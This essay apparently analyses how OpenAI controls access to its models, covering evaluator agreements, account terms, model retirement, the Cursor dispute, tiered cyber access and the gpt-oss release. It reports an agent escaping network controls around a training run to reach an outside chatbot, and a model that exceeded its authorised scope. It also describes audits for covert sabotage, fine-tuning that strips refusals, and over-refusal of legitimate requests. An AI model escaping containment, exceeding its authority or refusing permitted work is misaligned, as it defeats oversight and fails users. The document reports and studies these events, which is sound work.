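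This can put OpenAI only so far ahead. Epoch AI estimates that the company used only 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, so outsiders together had several times as much. Very few of them could have trained a frontier model with it, but comparing OpenAI with a single user overstates its dominance.

### Holding models back for safety

OpenAI can reply that it kept some of these models from the public because they were dangerous. Exame's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Proposes a Limit Until AI Is Safer* (2026, title translated from Portuguese) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI dropped the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, on the eve of its annual developer conference, after the model did worse in safety tests. The Journal reported that the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. OpenAI released the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September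 and GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later. Few critics of concentrated power would have wanted OpenAI to close the gap by selling a model with that fault to millions of people.

The reply is also strong because OpenAI restricted itself as well as its customers. After the break-in at Hugging Face, it paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on models it meant to release, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September, an agent slipped past the network controls around a training run and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Inference means running a model, so the pause covered much of what OpenAI's own researchers would have done with those models.

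The public falls further behind when OpenAI delays a release but goes on using the model, but has time to catch up when the company stops training and running its best models. The September pause was therefore much better evidence than the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra that OpenAI does not want to race ahead. Outsiders don't know whether its staff kept using GPT-6.1 Astra in some form after the company decided against selling it.

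But OpenAI itself chose which tests the model had to pass, judged the results, decided what to tell the public, and chose when to start again. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed OpenAI's reorganisation as a for-profit business, points out that before and after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI employees also decided how to test a model of unknown ability, whether to supervise it, and how quickly to resume work with it after only a partial repair. Customers and people who feared the model had no way to ask for an earlier release or a longer pause.

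This is still control even when the company uses it well, as in Pettit's example of the kind master. A family doctor might agree with every decision OpenAI made in the autumn of 2026, but her agreement would have had no effect on them.

OpenAI doesn't have complete freedom over safety decisions of this kind. The attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained commitments on them when they allowed the reorganisation, and the nonprofit foundation kept full authority over them. According to Not For Private Gain, the foundation is ultimately accountable for how OpenAI handled the incident. The attorneys general get their authority from the law, so it doesn't depend on how many people use ChatGPT.

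Pachocki would like the whole industry to share some of these decisions. Besides the shared limit on capability that OpenAI took up in its essay of 30 November, he proposed norms for evaluating new models by the time anyone first uses them. These norms are important for the gap between public and internal models because they would apply to internal use, which may start months before a launch or happen without one. But no company had to follow them, and the essay did not specify who would check whether companies were respecting the limit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

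### What outsiders can see inside

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, another safety group, each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August 2026 to study how it monitors its own AI agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some of the technical staff, but OpenAI escorted them on site and they worked on its devices, which never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose what it had removed.

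On 12 September Altman promised something more ambitious. Anthropic had just pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with about the same access as its employees, and he said that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, sets out what each of them is supposed to do:

- Apollo Research will put a team of six inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models could secretly work against the company, and whether anyone would notice.
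- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. A broader assessment of its monitoring depends on a further agreement.
- Transluce, a research lab, will spend six weeks on the quality of the tests that OpenAI uses to judge its models' behaviour, and hopes to return for about eight weeks early in 2027.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers to monitor and correct training runs.

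The published terms describe all of this as future work. Apollo's four months would end in mid-March 2027 even if its team had started on the day of the announcement.

The arrangement falls well short of Altman's promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI will choose which of its staff Apollo can interview, and can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Transluce can see only what OpenAI has approved in advance, and it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that METR's task is narrower than the one METR had proposed. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, so its tone should be treated with some caution. But thezvi, who welcomed the agreements and approved of the four choices, also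 concluded that the arrangement falls well short of the promise.

Former employees were harsher. OpenAI had recently dismissed Mikita Balesni and two other safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly while working with outsiders on safety. Balesni wrote that he had watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He had asked his colleagues why the auditors needed to do this when Altman had already promised access publicly, and he said nobody had a good answer. All three researchers saw the agreements as a retreat from that promise. They have a grievance against the company, but they had also worked closely on METR's report about the Hugging Face attack and knew better than most people what an outsider needs to see.

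OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential details, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so publicly. So the public may at least learn that there is something it has not been told, which the July researchers could not reveal.

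None of the four agreements covers the gap between OpenAI's best models and those the public can use. The assessors will mostly study whether OpenAI's models misbehave and whether its safeguards would catch them. One of Apollo's two reports will cover internal deployment, including whether models have tried to subvert the company while its staff were using them. That is useful to know, but it doesn't show whether the staff are using those models to get further ahead of everyone else. An assessor could find every model obedient while OpenAI had a large and growing advantage over the public, and the agreements don't require anyone to report that advantage.

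## Who can withdraw or narrow access

A customer can also lose a model she already relies on. How secure she is depends on what OpenAI would have to do to take it away. Most users of hosted models are less secure than a tenant with a two-year lease, whose landlord needs a reason for eviction that a court will accept, but more secure than a house guest, who can stay only as long as the host is willing. Their security varies a good deal with where they live and how much business they bring.

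### What the terms allow

If OpenAI closes a user's personal account and an appeal to the company fails, in most of the world the user can take the claim to a small claims court or a private arbitrator. OpenAI's terms don't let users combine their claims in a class action. An independent arbitrator could find that OpenAI broke the contract, but this is harder to show when the contract lets OpenAI decide whether a user has done something wrong.

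Users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom have more protection. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* require the company to act "reasonably and objectively" when it closes an account, which gives a judge a standard to apply. OpenAI also promises to make reasonable efforts to warn users in advance, with some exceptions, so that they can export their data. Users can sue in their local courts.

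The translator with a cheap ChatGPT plan loses much of this protection when she uses it for work. If she lives in Lisbon, an addendum to the European terms requires her to bring claims in San Francisco courts under California law. OpenAI accepts no liability for her lost profits, and it limits its total liability to $100 or what she paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. On a $20-a-month plan, that is $240, perhaps a day's earnings. Local law may override some of these limits.

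OpenAI can also change or end ChatGPT itself. It doesn't promise European users that it will offer its services "forever or in their current form". It gives users everywhere at least 30 days' notice before changing its terms in ways that seriously disadvantage them, and those who don't agree have to stop using the service.

People who build things inside ChatGPT have even less security. A teacher might spend weeks building a tutor for her class with a ChatGPT feature called custom GPTs. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), the company may remove her tutor "at any time for any reason without notice to you". Some business customers install OpenAI software on their own machines. Unless the software is open source, their licence ends when the contract does or when OpenAI gives written notice, and they must then delete every copy.

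OpenAI has closed accounts for different reasons. In February 2024 it shut down accounts that it linked to state-backed hackers from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A month earlier it had suspended the developer of Dean.Bot, a chatbot that imitated the American presidential candidate Dean Phillips, because OpenAI's rules barred political campaigning. Few people would object to banning the hackers. The rule against campaigning was defensible too, but it meant a private company decided whether a political group could use its technology during an election.

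Some people can't open an account because of where they live. American sanctions forbid OpenAI to serve certain countries, and OpenAI keeps its own list of the countries it supports. In June 2024 it warned developers in China, which was not on the list, that it would start blocking their use of the API on 9 July. Microsoft kept selling OpenAI's models to business customers there through its own cloud, so American law evidently didn't require a complete block. In 2025 OpenAI also began asking organisations for a government-issued identity document before they could use some of its most advanced models through the API.

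Rate limits, which cap how much a customer can use a model in a given period, are a milder restriction. They are necessary when computing capacity is short, and OpenAI's terms forbid users from bypassing them. But for someone who depends on heavy use, a tighter limit can have much the same effect as losing access.

OpenAI's terms bar both individuals and businesses from using its output to develop competing models, though the business terms allow some exceptions. The ban restricts what customers can do with text they own under the same terms, and makes it harder for them to use their access to compete with OpenAI. According to OpenAI, Elon Musk admitted under oath in 2026 that his AI company, xAI, had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI added that xAI has similar terms.

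### Retiring old models

Suppliers have good reasons to retire old models. Keeping a model available takes up chips even when few people use it, and its successor often does the same work better. API customers can tie their software to a dated version of a model, and OpenAI publishes the date that version will stop working. The warning can be shorter than OpenAI's normal minimum of six months, as Penda's clinics found with GPT-4o.

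ChatGPT users have had less warning. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying users after users protested. On 29 January 2026, it announced that it would remove the model again on 13 February. It gave low demand as a reason, writing that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Because ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, that was still several hundred thousand people.

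When a company retires a model, most users could switch to the newer one. Retirement is a bigger problem for people who need the same model to keep behaving the same way. A hospital that spent months checking a model's advice has to check the replacement, and a scientist can't repeat an experiment on a model that is no longer available.

### Cursor and SpaceX

Software developers use Cursor to write code with help from AI models made by several companies. In June 2026 SpaceX, which had already absorbed xAI, agreed to buy Cursor. Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX wanted a coding tool to compete with those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google. SpaceX was also training a model jointly with Cursor. The $60 billion purchase closed on 14 August.

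Two weeks later, OpenAI notified SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November. OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms. It said that Twitter, now part of SpaceX, had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and it cited Musk's testimony about xAI. OpenAI's contract with Cursor gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of owner. OpenAI gave 76 days' notice, the longest the contract allowed, but would not supply future models, including Astra.

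Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. He also played down the damage, saying OpenAI's models served only about 5% of Cursor's user traffic. Developers could still have used OpenAI's models in Cursor by paying OpenAI directly for API access or going through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud.

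Instead of cutting off access on 12 November, OpenAI extended the deadline that day without setting a new one, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December the two companies announced an agreement to keep OpenAI's models in the program, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build. The agreement went beyond the old arrangement by adding the GPT-6 models, including Astra. It also strengthened protections on the use of OpenAI's models and their output, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build*. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*.

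### Dangerous capabilities for approved customers

Tiered access means giving vetted customers capabilities that the general public is refused. OpenAI does this with GPT-6 Astra, whose public version refuses advanced cybersecurity work. *Path to Astra* (2026), which OpenAI published two days before the September release, attributes the restriction to tests in which Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected web browser and combined them into an attack that could run commands on the computer running the browser.

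OpenAI planned to offer Astra's advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers first, and then to more defenders through its Daybreak programme. In August it had announced plans to split the programme into two tiers, as ITPro's *OpenAI has paused work on its Astra AI model* reported. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work, and Daybreak Red is for authorised work that resembles an attack, such as breaking into a client's network to find its weaknesses. Security companies can also apply to build products on the Daybreak models, and OpenAI contacts those whose work it considers "a good fit".

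On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, to selected Daybreak Red customers, and planned to extend access to the rest over the following weeks. The same day, it gave all Daybreak Red customers access to an older and weaker model, GPT-5.6 Cyber. According to CNA, OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, rated as high severity. OpenAI said the model also helped to develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, of which 588 were previously unknown.

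Tiering affects ordinary customers too. OpenAI refuses a wider range of cyber requests from accounts it rates as higher risk, but *Path to Astra* doesn't explain how the company rates accounts or whether it tells their owners. OpenAI also warned that its safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. When the monitor pauses a task, a ChatGPT user may be able to review it and let it continue, but an API customer's task stops.

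### How good the defence is

OpenAI can defend these powers by arguing that refusing dangerous requests protects people who are not its customers. This is a very good argument for the limits on GPT-6 Cyber. The Linux kernel runs most of the world's servers and every Android phone, and its maintainers needed a head start on attackers, as did the defenders who used Anthropic's Mythos. Letting a billion users make such requests would have endangered everyone who relies on those machines.

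The argument justifies limits, but it doesn't show that OpenAI sets them in the right place. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but a model that refused everything would score 100%. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 cybersecurity requests come from attackers, and Astra refuses 91.5% of those and 5% of the honest ones. It would then refuse about 92 attackers' requests and 495 honest ones, so more than four in five refusals would be mistakes. The share of attackers and the 5% rate are invented, and OpenAI has not published the real figures.

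OpenAI's defenders can also point out that every supplier sets terms. Davidson, Muir and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, compared the terms of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI in November 2025 and found that they varied substantially. Anthropic has also restricted a coding company's access. In June 2025 it sharply reduced the supply of its Claude models to Windsurf, a competitor of Cursor, on less than five days' notice, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. OpenAI treated Cursor rather well by comparison. But this shows only that OpenAI is no worse than its competitors, and customers of any of these companies could face the same problem.

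Being able to switch to a rival is a better defence, at least for some customers. Cursor's developers could choose other companies' models, so most of them would hardly have noticed the loss of OpenAI's. A security researcher whom Astra refuses has fewer alternatives, because Anthropic also restricts its strongest cyber capabilities. She may be able to use an open-weight model, as Hugging Face did in July, if one is good enough for the job.

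### Safety or business

OpenAI seems to have limited Astra mainly for safety. The best evidence is that the limits probably cost it money. Astra, its best product on sale, refused to do advanced cyber work for anyone outside the approved groups, including customers who posed no competitive threat. Exclusivity may have offset some of the loss, since companies will pay for tools that others can't get.

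The Cursor case is much harder to judge. OpenAI's withdrawal hurt one customer just after a competitor had bought it. IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), an analysis by a market research firm, argued that the withdrawal turned access to models into a "competitive instrument" and strengthened Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool. But OpenAI had specific grounds for distrusting Musk's companies, and a breach could be a safety problem as well as a commercial one, because a company that copies a model's abilities by training on its output doesn't necessarily copy its safeguards.

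The exceptions OpenAI allowed slightly weaken the safety explanation, because a developer who paid OpenAI directly would still have used its models inside a program that SpaceX owned. OpenAI could reply that it would have had a contract with each of these developers and could have closed the account of anyone who broke it.

The reversal didn't settle the question. OpenAI credited "important technical progress" for the agreement, but the companies did not publish details of the protections. They may have solved the problem that worried OpenAI in August. Or OpenAI may have wanted the revenue before its planned stock market flotation, or SpaceX may have hoped to sell OpenAI computing capacity. Clubic attributes both of these guesses to TechCrunch, and nobody has confirmed either. Someone who saw only the public statements could reasonably believe any of the three explanations.

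Companies can also have safety reasons for decisions that they explain in commercial terms. OpenAI cited low use when it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, but several families had already sued it, alleging that the model had contributed to a relative's suicide. Safety, or the fear of further lawsuits, may well have influenced the decision. The ban on building competing models has a clearer purpose, which is presumably mainly commercial. It may occasionally stop someone from copying a dangerous ability, but it applies just as much to a harmless translation model.

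Outsiders have learned most about motives and conduct when the law forced people to disclose them. Musk's admission about xAI came in sworn testimony, and a lawsuit made public Altman's 2015 email proposing that five people decide the hard cases. OpenAI could make its motives easier to judge by publishing the criteria for Daybreak, how many applicants it refuses, and how often its safeguards block legitimate work.

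### Could outsiders reverse the decision?

OpenAI made all the decisions in the table below. The last two columns show whether outsiders can change each decision and whether they can still do so if the company objects, which are the two conditions for a check on the company's power.

| Decision | Notice | Recourse | Could outsiders change it? | Even if OpenAI objected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a personal account, most of the world | None promised, except for inactive accounts | Appeal to OpenAI, then arbitration or small claims court | Sometimes | Only by proving a breach of contract or of the law |
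| Closing a personal account, Europe | Reasonable efforts to warn the user | Appeal to OpenAI, then local courts | Yes | Yes, if OpenAI acted unreasonably |
| Blocking the API in China, July 2024 | About two weeks | Buying through Microsoft, for some businesses | No, though some could get round it | No |
| Removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT, February 2026 | 15 days | Complaint | An earlier protest won a delay | No |
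| Ending standard API access to GPT-4o, January 2027 | Three months | Dedicated capacity, if OpenAI agrees to sell it | Some large customers may get an exception | No |
| Ending Cursor's supply, November 2026 | 76 days, then an open-ended extension | Negotiation | Yes, OpenAI reversed it | Probably not |
| Limiting Astra's cyber capabilities, September 2026 | Two days before release | Application to Daybreak | Approved customers get an exception | No |
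| Limiting GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers, November 2026 | Limited from the start | Application to Daybreak Red | Approved customers get an exception | No |

Only European users with personal accounts clearly have a check on OpenAI, because a court can overrule the company when it closes an account without good reason. This protection does not depend on how many people use ChatGPT. It is also limited, since a court that restored an account would not normally require OpenAI to keep a particular model running.

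SpaceX got the decision on Cursor reversed, but it needed OpenAI's agreement. The contract limited OpenAI somewhat, because it could cancel over the change of owner only within a set period. SpaceX could presumably have sued if OpenAI had cancelled after that period ended. Nothing in OpenAI's account of the contract suggests that SpaceX could have forced it to supply Astra. SpaceX was also worth more than $2 trillion in June, and few customers who lose access have that much bargaining power.

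The public can't overturn the limits on Astra and GPT-6 Cyber, which is partly an advantage, because letting any angry customer unlock the models would defeat the limits' purpose. But an independent panel with security expertise could hear appeals from honest researchers whom OpenAI had refused, and could order it to admit them. OpenAI would still keep the models away from criminals, but it would no longer have the final word on who counts as a defender.

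## What the 2025 open-weight release gave away

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI published two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI cannot withdraw access from people who downloaded them, so those people don't need a court or an appeals panel to protect it. The release is also OpenAI's main evidence that it provides for people who need their own copy, and the strength of that evidence depends on how capable the models were and what OpenAI kept back.

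### From a Reddit answer to a release

OpenAI had not published the weights of a language model since GPT-2 in 2019. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which reasoned about as well as OpenAI's models at a much lower reported cost, and let anyone download it. When Altman was asked about releasing weights during a Reddit question session on January 31 (Fortune, 2025), he replied that he personally thought "we have been on the wrong side of history here" and that OpenAI needed a different open-source strategy (quoted in Willison). He added that some of his colleagues disagreed and that it was not the company's highest priority.

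Two months later OpenAI announced that it would publish a model. Its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said start-ups and developers wanted things that hosted services handle badly, such as running a model on their own premises or keeping full control of their data.

In July, a week before the planned launch, Altman postponed it without giving a new date. BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* reported that he wanted more safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas", and that he pointed out that weights, once released, "can't be pulled back". The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes his colleague Aidan Clark: "This one can't be deprecated." OpenAI routinely deprecates its hosted models, meaning that it announces their retirement. It was about to give up that power over a language model for the first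 time in nearly six years, and it spent another three and a half weeks on tests before releasing the weights.

### The models and their scores

Both models take in and produce only text, and both reason in writing before they answer. The larger one has about 117 billion weights. At the usual 16 bits each, these would fill about 234 gigabytes, too much for most small organisations to run. OpenAI stored most of them in a little over four bits each, which reduced the file to about 65 gigabytes. It also divided each layer into 128 "experts", only four of which process any one token, so the model uses about 5 billion weights at a time and is fast for its size. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model fits on a single data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller one, with about 21 billion weights, runs in 16 gigabytes, which many laptops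 have.

OpenAI released both models under Apache 2.0, an open-source licence that lets anyone use, alter and sell them without paying, as long as they pass on the licence and its notices. OpenAI also added a short usage policy, mainly asking users to obey the law.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) says that the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, matched or exceeded o4-mini, a small closed model from April 2025, in competition coding, general problem solving and software tool use, and did better in mathematics and on health questions. The model card, published the same day, makes the more modest claim that the larger model was "approaching" o4-mini. This fits the test results better. On a test of handling shop customers' requests with software tools, gpt-oss-120b scored 67.8% and o4-mini 70.4%. On a general knowledge test in 14 languages, their averages were 81.3% and 85.2%. When asked for facts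 about people without web search, gpt-oss-120b gave a wrong answer 49% of the time and o4-mini 36%. OpenAI attributed this to size, since smaller models hold less knowledge.

*OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025) reports that OpenAI declined to publish a comparison with Chinese open models at the launch and left that to others. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, OpenAI reported a score of 80.1% for gpt-oss-120b, close to the 81.3% that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had measured for the latest version of DeepSeek R1, a model more than five times as large. The best closed model in that comparison, xAI's Grok 4, scored 87.7%. Some developers still found OpenAI's open models underwhelming. Altman didn't dispute that they lacked many of the abilities of OpenAI's commercial products, and said his team had aimed at one main use, coding agents that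 run on the user's own machine.

When OpenAI gave away its open models, it had a much better model ready to sell as a hosted service. It launched that model, GPT-5, two days later. On the hardest part of HealthBench, OpenAI's own test of health conversations, GPT-5 scored 46.2% and gpt-oss-120b scored 30.0%. Fortune's *OpenAI's open-source pivot shows how U.S. tech is trying to catch up* (2025) suggested that the open models might turn out to be more consequential than GPT-5.

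### What a holder of the weights can and can't do

A family practice that wants a model to check its doctors' notes can now download one from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. The table compares this practice with one that pays OpenAI for a hosted model.

| What the practice may want | Its own copy of gpt-oss | A model hosted by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Run it with no internet connection | Yes | No |
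| Fine-tune it | Yes, on any data | Not for new customers |
| Keep the same version | Indefinitely | Until OpenAI retires it |
| Train a competing model on its output | Yes | Generally prohibited |
| See the training data | No | No |
| Repeat or correct the original training | No | No |
| Get improvements | No | Yes, when OpenAI releases them |

The practice benefits a lot from what the first four rows list. It also doesn't need a healthcare agreement with OpenAI, because OpenAI never receives its patients' records.

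The model is also good enough to be useful. On HealthBench, OpenAI reported that gpt-oss-120b nearly matched o3, then one of its best models, and beat GPT-4o, the model behind the tool in Penda's clinics, by a wide margin. A practice could now keep a copy of gpt-oss-120b for good. HealthBench tests conversations about health rather than checking notes, so the practice would have to try the model on its own notes before relying on it.

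The practice would also have to pay to run the larger version. A chip with 80 gigabytes of memory cost about $25,000 to $30,000 in 2025. Renting one at $2.50 an hour for 50 opening hours a week would cost about $6,500 a year. The laptop version costs next to nothing to run but is a good deal weaker on medicine. It scored 42.5% on HealthBench, against 57.6% for the larger model, and 10.8% against 30.0% on the hard questions. The practice could also pay by use at one of the many companies that host the larger model, such as IBM, which offered it on release day (Ruiz and Patel, *OpenAI's open-source models available on IBM watsonx.ai*). The practice's records would then leave the building again, though it could change hosts without changing models.

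The practice gains control of the model but also takes on work that OpenAI does for its hosted customers. Ruiz and Patel note that the models come without content filters and users have to supply their own safeguards. OpenAI wrote that gpt-oss is not intended for the diagnosis or treatment of disease, so a doctor who relied on a bad warning could hardly blame the company. The model's training data also ends in June 2024, so by the end of 2026 it will lack information on two and a half years of new drugs and changed guidelines, unless the practice gives it newer documents or trains it further.

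Outsiders can't see the data that gpt-oss-120b was trained on. OpenAI described it in a few lines as trillions of tokens of mostly English text, focused on science, technology and code, with hazardous material about weapons filtered out. Outsiders can't check that description or fill gaps in the data. On a multilingual test, the model scored 72.3% in Swahili, against 81.3% for o4-mini. OpenAI wrote that open models may be "especially impactful in global health", but although a Kenyan clinic could fine-tune the model on Swahili text, it couldn't redo the original training with more Swahili.

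A group of universities could raise the money for the final training run of gpt-oss-120b, but it would lack OpenAI's data and methods. The run took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, which would cost about $4 million at $2 an hour. Goldman reports that OpenAI kept the training data and methods behind its best models secret. Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, thought OpenAI had deliberately built gpt-oss from publicly known parts so that the weights would give away nothing about its other models. OpenAI wrote that it had used its most advanced training techniques. Both can be true, since outsiders cannot tell from a finished model how it was trained.

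Based on Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2025, all the company's chips together could have done the model's training run in about 75 minutes. This understates the cost of developing the model because it leaves out earlier experiments, and Altman described the release as the result of "billions of dollars of research". But the short training time suggests that OpenAI could publish models of this quality often if it wanted to.

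A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers. OpenAI normally shows customers of its hosted models only a summary of this working, but with gpt-oss anyone can read all of it. OpenAI had also avoided training the gpt-oss models to make their working look good, so that outside researchers could study whether it reveals misbehaviour.

### The reasons OpenAI gave

OpenAI's *Open weights and AI for all* (2025), published on the day of the release, presented the models as part of the company's effort to keep AI "available to the many and not concentrated in the hands of the few". The company had in mind small organisations, poorer countries, and governments whose data must stay within their territory.

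The same post gives a different reason: other countries would then build on "US-led rails". OpenAI argued that the country whose models spread furthest sets the standards that others follow, and it called AI models a form of soft power. In August Altman told a small group of reporters that without OpenAI's models the world would have ended up "mostly built on Chinese open source models" (CNBC's report, on Newsio as *OpenAI's Altman warns the U.S. is underestimating China's next-gen AI threat*, 2025). He said this concern "loomed large" in the decision but was not the only factor.

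These two reasons can favor different outcomes. If the aim is to keep power out of a few hands, it shouldn't matter much whether a school in Brazil runs an American model or a Chinese one, as long as nobody can take its copy away, but the choice matters a great deal if the aim is American influence. OpenAI would say that American models carry democratic values, so spreading them serves both aims. This may be partly right, since a model's training shapes how it answers political questions. But open weights are a rather weak way to gain influence, because a government that holds gpt-oss can keep using it after a quarrel with Washington and can retrain it to answer differently, whereas a government that relies on OpenAI's API can do neither.

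OpenAI also had a commercial reason for the release. OpenAI's Greg Brockman told Albergotti (2025), in *OpenAI launches new open models, rivaling offerings by DeepSeek and Meta*, that he expected customers to choose one provider "that is able to give them everything", and that the open models would be "very good for our existing business". Companies were already running free models for simple jobs and paying for the best models for hard ones. If the free model also came from OpenAI, these customers would stay with OpenAI for both. Albergotti thought it might cost OpenAI fairly little to make open models slightly worse than the ones it sells.

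The practice has its copy of the weights whatever OpenAI's motives were, but those motives are more useful for predicting what OpenAI will do next. A company that publishes weights to win customers, or to compete with China, has a reason to stop when that no longer works.

### Testing what an attacker could do

In one of the tests that held up the release in July, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as they could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) calls this malicious fine-tuning. Developers generally check an open model by asking it for dangerous help and counting how often it refuses. But anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away, so the count is a poor measure of what an attacker could get.

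They imagined an attacker who had strong technical skills, millions of dollars' worth of computing and the ability to collect specialist data, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They then used OpenAI's reinforcement learning tools, which are probably better than anything such an attacker would have.

The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model stayed about as capable as before. For biology, they gave it a web browser and trained it on specialist datasets, including laboratory protocols in which it had to find mistakes inserted by another OpenAI model. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a system to find hidden text.

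The biology training worked to some extent. The altered model beat o3 by one point on one of four in-house tests and did worse on the other three. On four tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" level, at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. The cybersecurity training achieved very little. On the hardest exercises, which simulate a whole network, every model scored zero without hints. The altered model failed mostly because it wasted time on slow commands or gave up too early on a promising approach.

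Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might slightly increase the biological help available from open models but would not advance the frontier much, and OpenAI went ahead. OpenAI had declined to compare gpt-oss with Chinese models in ordinary ability, but it did compare them when assessing risk, where a strong Chinese model made its own release look less risky.

The comparison was fair, though. The researchers did not put the Chinese models through the same malicious training, so if anything they made gpt-oss look more dangerous beside them than it was. The other weaknesses made gpt-oss look less dangerous. The training sets were small and contained no real, previously unknown software flaws, and the model had only simple tools. The researchers didn't train it on the hazardous texts that OpenAI had filtered out, which might have taught it things that reinforcement learning can't.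 Most of the tests used harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, and some results varied by several points because of chance. A determined attacker in 2027 will also have better methods than anyone had in 2025, and will be able to use them on the same weights.

OpenAI designed the test, ran it and decided what followed from it, but it showed a draft to three outside reviewers (METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang). They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as urgent. Because the weights are open, anyone with enough computing power can later repeat the attack, which nobody can do with a hosted model, and publish the results even if OpenAI dislikes them.

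If OpenAI keeps to this standard, it can't release open weights for anything close to its best models. It treated ChatGPT agent, a hosted product, as "High" for biology in July 2025, a few weeks before gpt-oss came out, and by September 2026 it had rated GPT-6 Astra at the more serious "Critical" level for cybersecurity. As its hosted models improve, the gap between them and what it can safely give away grows. Wallace and colleagues hoped for new techniques that would stop people retraining a model for harmful purposes, and they warned that even small open models might soon reach the "High" level. They also saw a danger in judging each release only by what it adds to existing models, because many small increases in capability could add up to a dangerous one.

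This is a respectable reason for OpenAI to hold back. It also means that, under the company's own rules, its open models will be strong enough to help a clinic but not to let anyone rival OpenAI.

### Who builds on it

Many people use the models. By the end of 2025, gpt-oss had millions of downloads a month on Hugging Face. Download counts are a poor measure of the number of users, because some servers download a new copy every time they start, and people who use a model through a host never download it.

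The models that developers derive from existing ones are a better sign of what the world is building on. Researchers at Stanford University reported that 63% of new fine-tuned and derivative models on Hugging Face in September 2025, the month after OpenAI released gpt-oss, were based on Chinese models. By then, Alibaba's Qwen had overtaken Meta's Llama as the most downloaded model family on the site. One month was too short for gpt-oss to have its full effect, but the picture was similar in October 2026, when PYMNTS described Chinese laboratories as having led the open-weight race for most of the year. The American challengers that month were Nvidia and a start-up called Reflection, and companies were already tuning Nvidia's models for work on financial documents.

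So the outcome that Altman wanted to prevent had largely come about, although Chinese models might have spread further still without gpt-oss.

OpenAI seems to have done little to follow it up. In October 2025 it published gpt-oss-safeguard, two open-weight models fine-tuned from the originals to judge whether a text breaks rules that the user writes. No general-purpose successor to gpt-oss appears to have come out by the start of December 2026. A user on OpenAI's forum was still asking for one in 2026, in *Requests to open source additional OpenAI models*. OpenAI lists five releases between 22 September and 4 November 2026 and describes none of them as open-weight. GPT-6.2, released on 17 November, is also a hosted model.

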